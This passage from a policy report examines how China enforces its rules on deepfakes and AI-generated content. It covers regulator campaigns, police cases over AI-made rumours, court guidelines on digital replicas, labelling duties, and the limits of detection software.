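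Shanghai's regulator gave a more detailed account of its targets in 2025. According to TechNode, the regulator listed six types of violation, including one-click tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces or voices, and unregistered AI services. It reported removing more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, and penalising more than 1,400 accounts. If these figures cover the same weeks as the national ones, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the items removed across China. Shanghai may have counted over a longer period or more generously, but the comparison is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of the totals.

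The CAC seldom says which rule a campaign figure relates to. The labelling measures were not yet in force in the spring of 2025, so the duty to label came from older rules, chiefly those on deep synthesis. The case that most clearly matches the deep synthesis rules also dates from 2025, when Zhejiang's regulator ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports the order but does not name its legal basis. Unregistered chatbots mostly fall under separate measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. By 2026 the CAC could use all of these rules as well as the labelling measures.

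The authorities do enforce the rules, but their campaigns reach only a small part of what people post. Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, puts daily video uploads in China at more than 130 million. Even the six million items removed in the first phase of 2026 would be less than 5% of one day's uploads. Platforms do much more on their own. Xiaohongshu, a social network known abroad as Rednote, handled more than 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April 2026, about 30 times as many as the CAC reported for all platforms in the phase that followed.

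### Rumours, parody and the army's image

The CAC focuses on companies and platforms, as Qian explains, while the police pursue individual users in parallel campaigns called Jingwang ("cleaning the web"). On 24 November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a notice describing ten cases of rumours made with AI. Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) reproduces the notice. One man had generated a video of tourists fleeing as the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsed, with a caption saying it was safer to stay at home. Others had made up stories about a flooded night market in Guangzhou, an outbreak of norovirus and a factory making poisonous artificial rice.

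The police took criminal measures, which can include detention before trial, in three of the cases and imposed administrative penalties in the other seven. The notice cites two laws, neither specific to AI, and does not mention the deep synthesis rules. Under the law on public security penalties, deliberately spreading rumours to disturb public order can bring up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about US$150). The Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison for false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents that seriously disrupt social order, and up to seven if the consequences are serious.

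Few people would object to action against a fake disaster video, a tool for digitally undressing strangers or a cloned celebrity selling goods, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the rules restrict lawful expression. Some other published cases provide more.

In June 2026 the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to make false or vulgar content about the armed forces. Several had invented sentimental stories to gain followers, such as one about a pregnant woman whose husband had died on a mission. Others had used AI to "mock or distort the image of military-related public figures" (Jiang 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). The CAC said such content damaged the military's image. Of these cases, this is the closest to a penalty for political satire, although it is impossible to tell without the videos whether they were satire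 or crude abuse.

The CAC has also acted against parodies of fictional characters. Its September statement lists accounts that used AI to rework classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, contradicting the characters' established images and inventing lurid plots. The CAC calls some of this material "digital swill", a term that Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) explains as low-grade content with muddled logic, harmful values and distorted cultural narratives. These videos don't mislead anyone about real events, and fictional characters can't sue for damage to their reputations. The CAC says the accounts were dealt with under the law and under agreements, presumably the platforms' terms of service. A user who loses an account for breaching those terms may never learn whether the video was illegal.

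Some rumour cases touch on real grievances. In August 2026 the police published 15 cases of false claims about floods and other disasters, described in Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). In one, AI-generated material showed a food courier clinging to a utility pole during a typhoon, with ten deliveries still to complete. The scene was invented and the police treated it simply as a rumour, but couriers' working conditions had drawn public anger since 2020.

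Another case relates to the worry that officials will decide what is authentic. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Yangzhou who said that a company's official video of a drifting car was made with AI and that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. The police judged both claims to be fabrications and included his case among 14 involving rumours that harmed businesses. They may well have been right about the video, but the state took a company's side in a dispute over whether footage was genuine, and the man had not made a deepfake.

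The official totals also do not show how much lawful speech the rules suppress. They combine pornography, fraud, missing labels and political material in a single number, and the CAC does not publish the items or say how many users appealed successfully. The police and the CAC also choose which cases to publicise, and they have little reason to choose ones that would look like censorship. The published cases mostly concern hoaxes, but this does not show whether the rules are applied narrowly or broadly.

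Self-censorship would leave no record, and neither would a prompt that a company's software refuses. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, put 2,303 questions to 20 language models to see how well the answers met Chinese content requirements. Foreign models also complied to a high degree, and the models seemed to differ mainly in areas close to ideology. This is some evidence that developers' choices matter most on political topics, but the test covered chatbots' answers and not face-swapping or video tools.

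### Protection through the courts

Individuals have gained more from the courts than from the campaigns, or at least the gains are easier to identify. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided China's first case about an AI-generated voice, ruling that recreating someone's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for AI disputes in general, summarised in Beijing Review's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The guidelines make it an infringement to create or distribute a recognisable digital replica of someone without consent.

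Under the guidelines, anyone who deliberately prompts a system to produce material that infringes someone else's rights can be liable for the harm. A provider can be liable if it is notified of infringing content and fails to act in time. This is a lighter burden than under the deep synthesis rules, which require providers to look for bad content without waiting for a complaint. A person facing serious and irreversible harm, for example from a fake that spreads false sexual claims, can ask for an injunction.

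Wu Xiaolin, a Beijing lawyer quoted in *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes* (Chen, 2026), said that the top court's guidelines apply the personality rights in the Civil Code directly and no longer rely on "administrative documents". A victim can therefore seek a remedy without relying on the deep synthesis rules or waiting for the CAC to act.

Civil law can also restrict speech. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that a Beijing court ruled in March 2026 against a user who had used AI to make videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued, saying that the videos damaged its own reputation, and won an apology and compensation.

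The court said that users must check AI-generated material before they publish it, and counted the missing label and missing sources against the defendant. That duty is reasonable for claims about a dead person's drug use, but it will be a greater burden on someone who suspects an employer of overworking staff and cannot yet prove it.

### What the labelling measures added

In March 2025, the CAC and three other bodies issued the labelling measures, which turned the marking duties in the deep synthesis rules into detailed instructions. Qian describes the measures as implementing rules that leave the deep synthesis rules in force, so a penalty under the measures also indirectly enforces the older marking duties. An accompanying compulsory national standard specifies details such as the size of the visible label and how to write metadata into each type of file.

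The metadata must contain the provider's name or code and a number for the content, but need not name the user. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, has written that labelling is meant to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The system is therefore meant to trace content as well as warn the audience.

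The biggest change is for the platforms where people share content. They must check uploaded files for metadata and add a visible notice if they find it. If they find none, they must still add a notice when the user declares the content to be AI-made or when their own software flags it as possibly AI-made. Users must declare AI-made content. They may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the metadata must stay, and the provider must first set out the user's duties in an agreement and then keep a log for at least six months.

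According to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, sanctions for breaches may come from other laws. The CAC's action in February 2026, which targeted users' accounts, was the first major one it had disclosed since labelling became mandatory, according to Li (2026) in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*. In April the CAC turned to the makers of AI tools and named three ByteDance products that had failed to label content effectively: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina), and the AI character chat app Maoxiang (Catbox).

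Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Neither that report nor TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) mentions a fine. The CAC based the action on the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures. It did not cite the deep synthesis rules, even though those rules were written for face- and video-editing apps.

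Jimeng also illustrates the commercial pressure against labels. Qian found that it watermarked free users' work but let paying subscribers go without watermarks. The measures allow unmarked copies under certain conditions, and it is unclear from reports of the April sanctions whether this arrangement was one of the reasons for them.

In May 2026 the CAC ordered platforms to require users to label short videos before publishing them. Users must choose from categories that cover fiction as well as AI, according to China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). Yicai Global (2026) reported that the CAC had removed more than 520,000 fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos since January and penalised over 68,000 accounts. Some of these may also be in the February figures, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

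It is harder to establish whether the labels work. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reports little systematic, independent evidence on how social media platforms apply AI labels, and its audit covers Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in the EU. Individual researchers have recorded observations of Chinese platforms. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes unlabelled AI landscapes and ancient towns on Chinese social media, and clips on Xiaohongshu that mix real footage with generated scenery. In early June 2026, after the year's main campaign had begun, Qian found many plainly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat. Neither source used a random sample, so the share of AI content that escapes labelling is unknown.

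The likely reason is that files easily lose their metadata, so platforms have to rely on software that estimates whether content is AI-generated. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors recognised 91% of wholly AI-generated images but only 55% of real pictures partly altered by AI. Face-swaps fall into the second group, so detection is weaker for the kind of fake that first worried Chinese regulators. China has no binding standard for how accurate a platform's detection must be.

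The software also mistakes human work for AI output. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that the platforms have marked posts they wrote themselves as AI-made because the posts followed a popular template. Qian thinks such errors discourage people from posting and give them a reason to learn how to evade detection. Some digital artists, tired of the notice "may contain AI" on their pictures, have begun to livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs.
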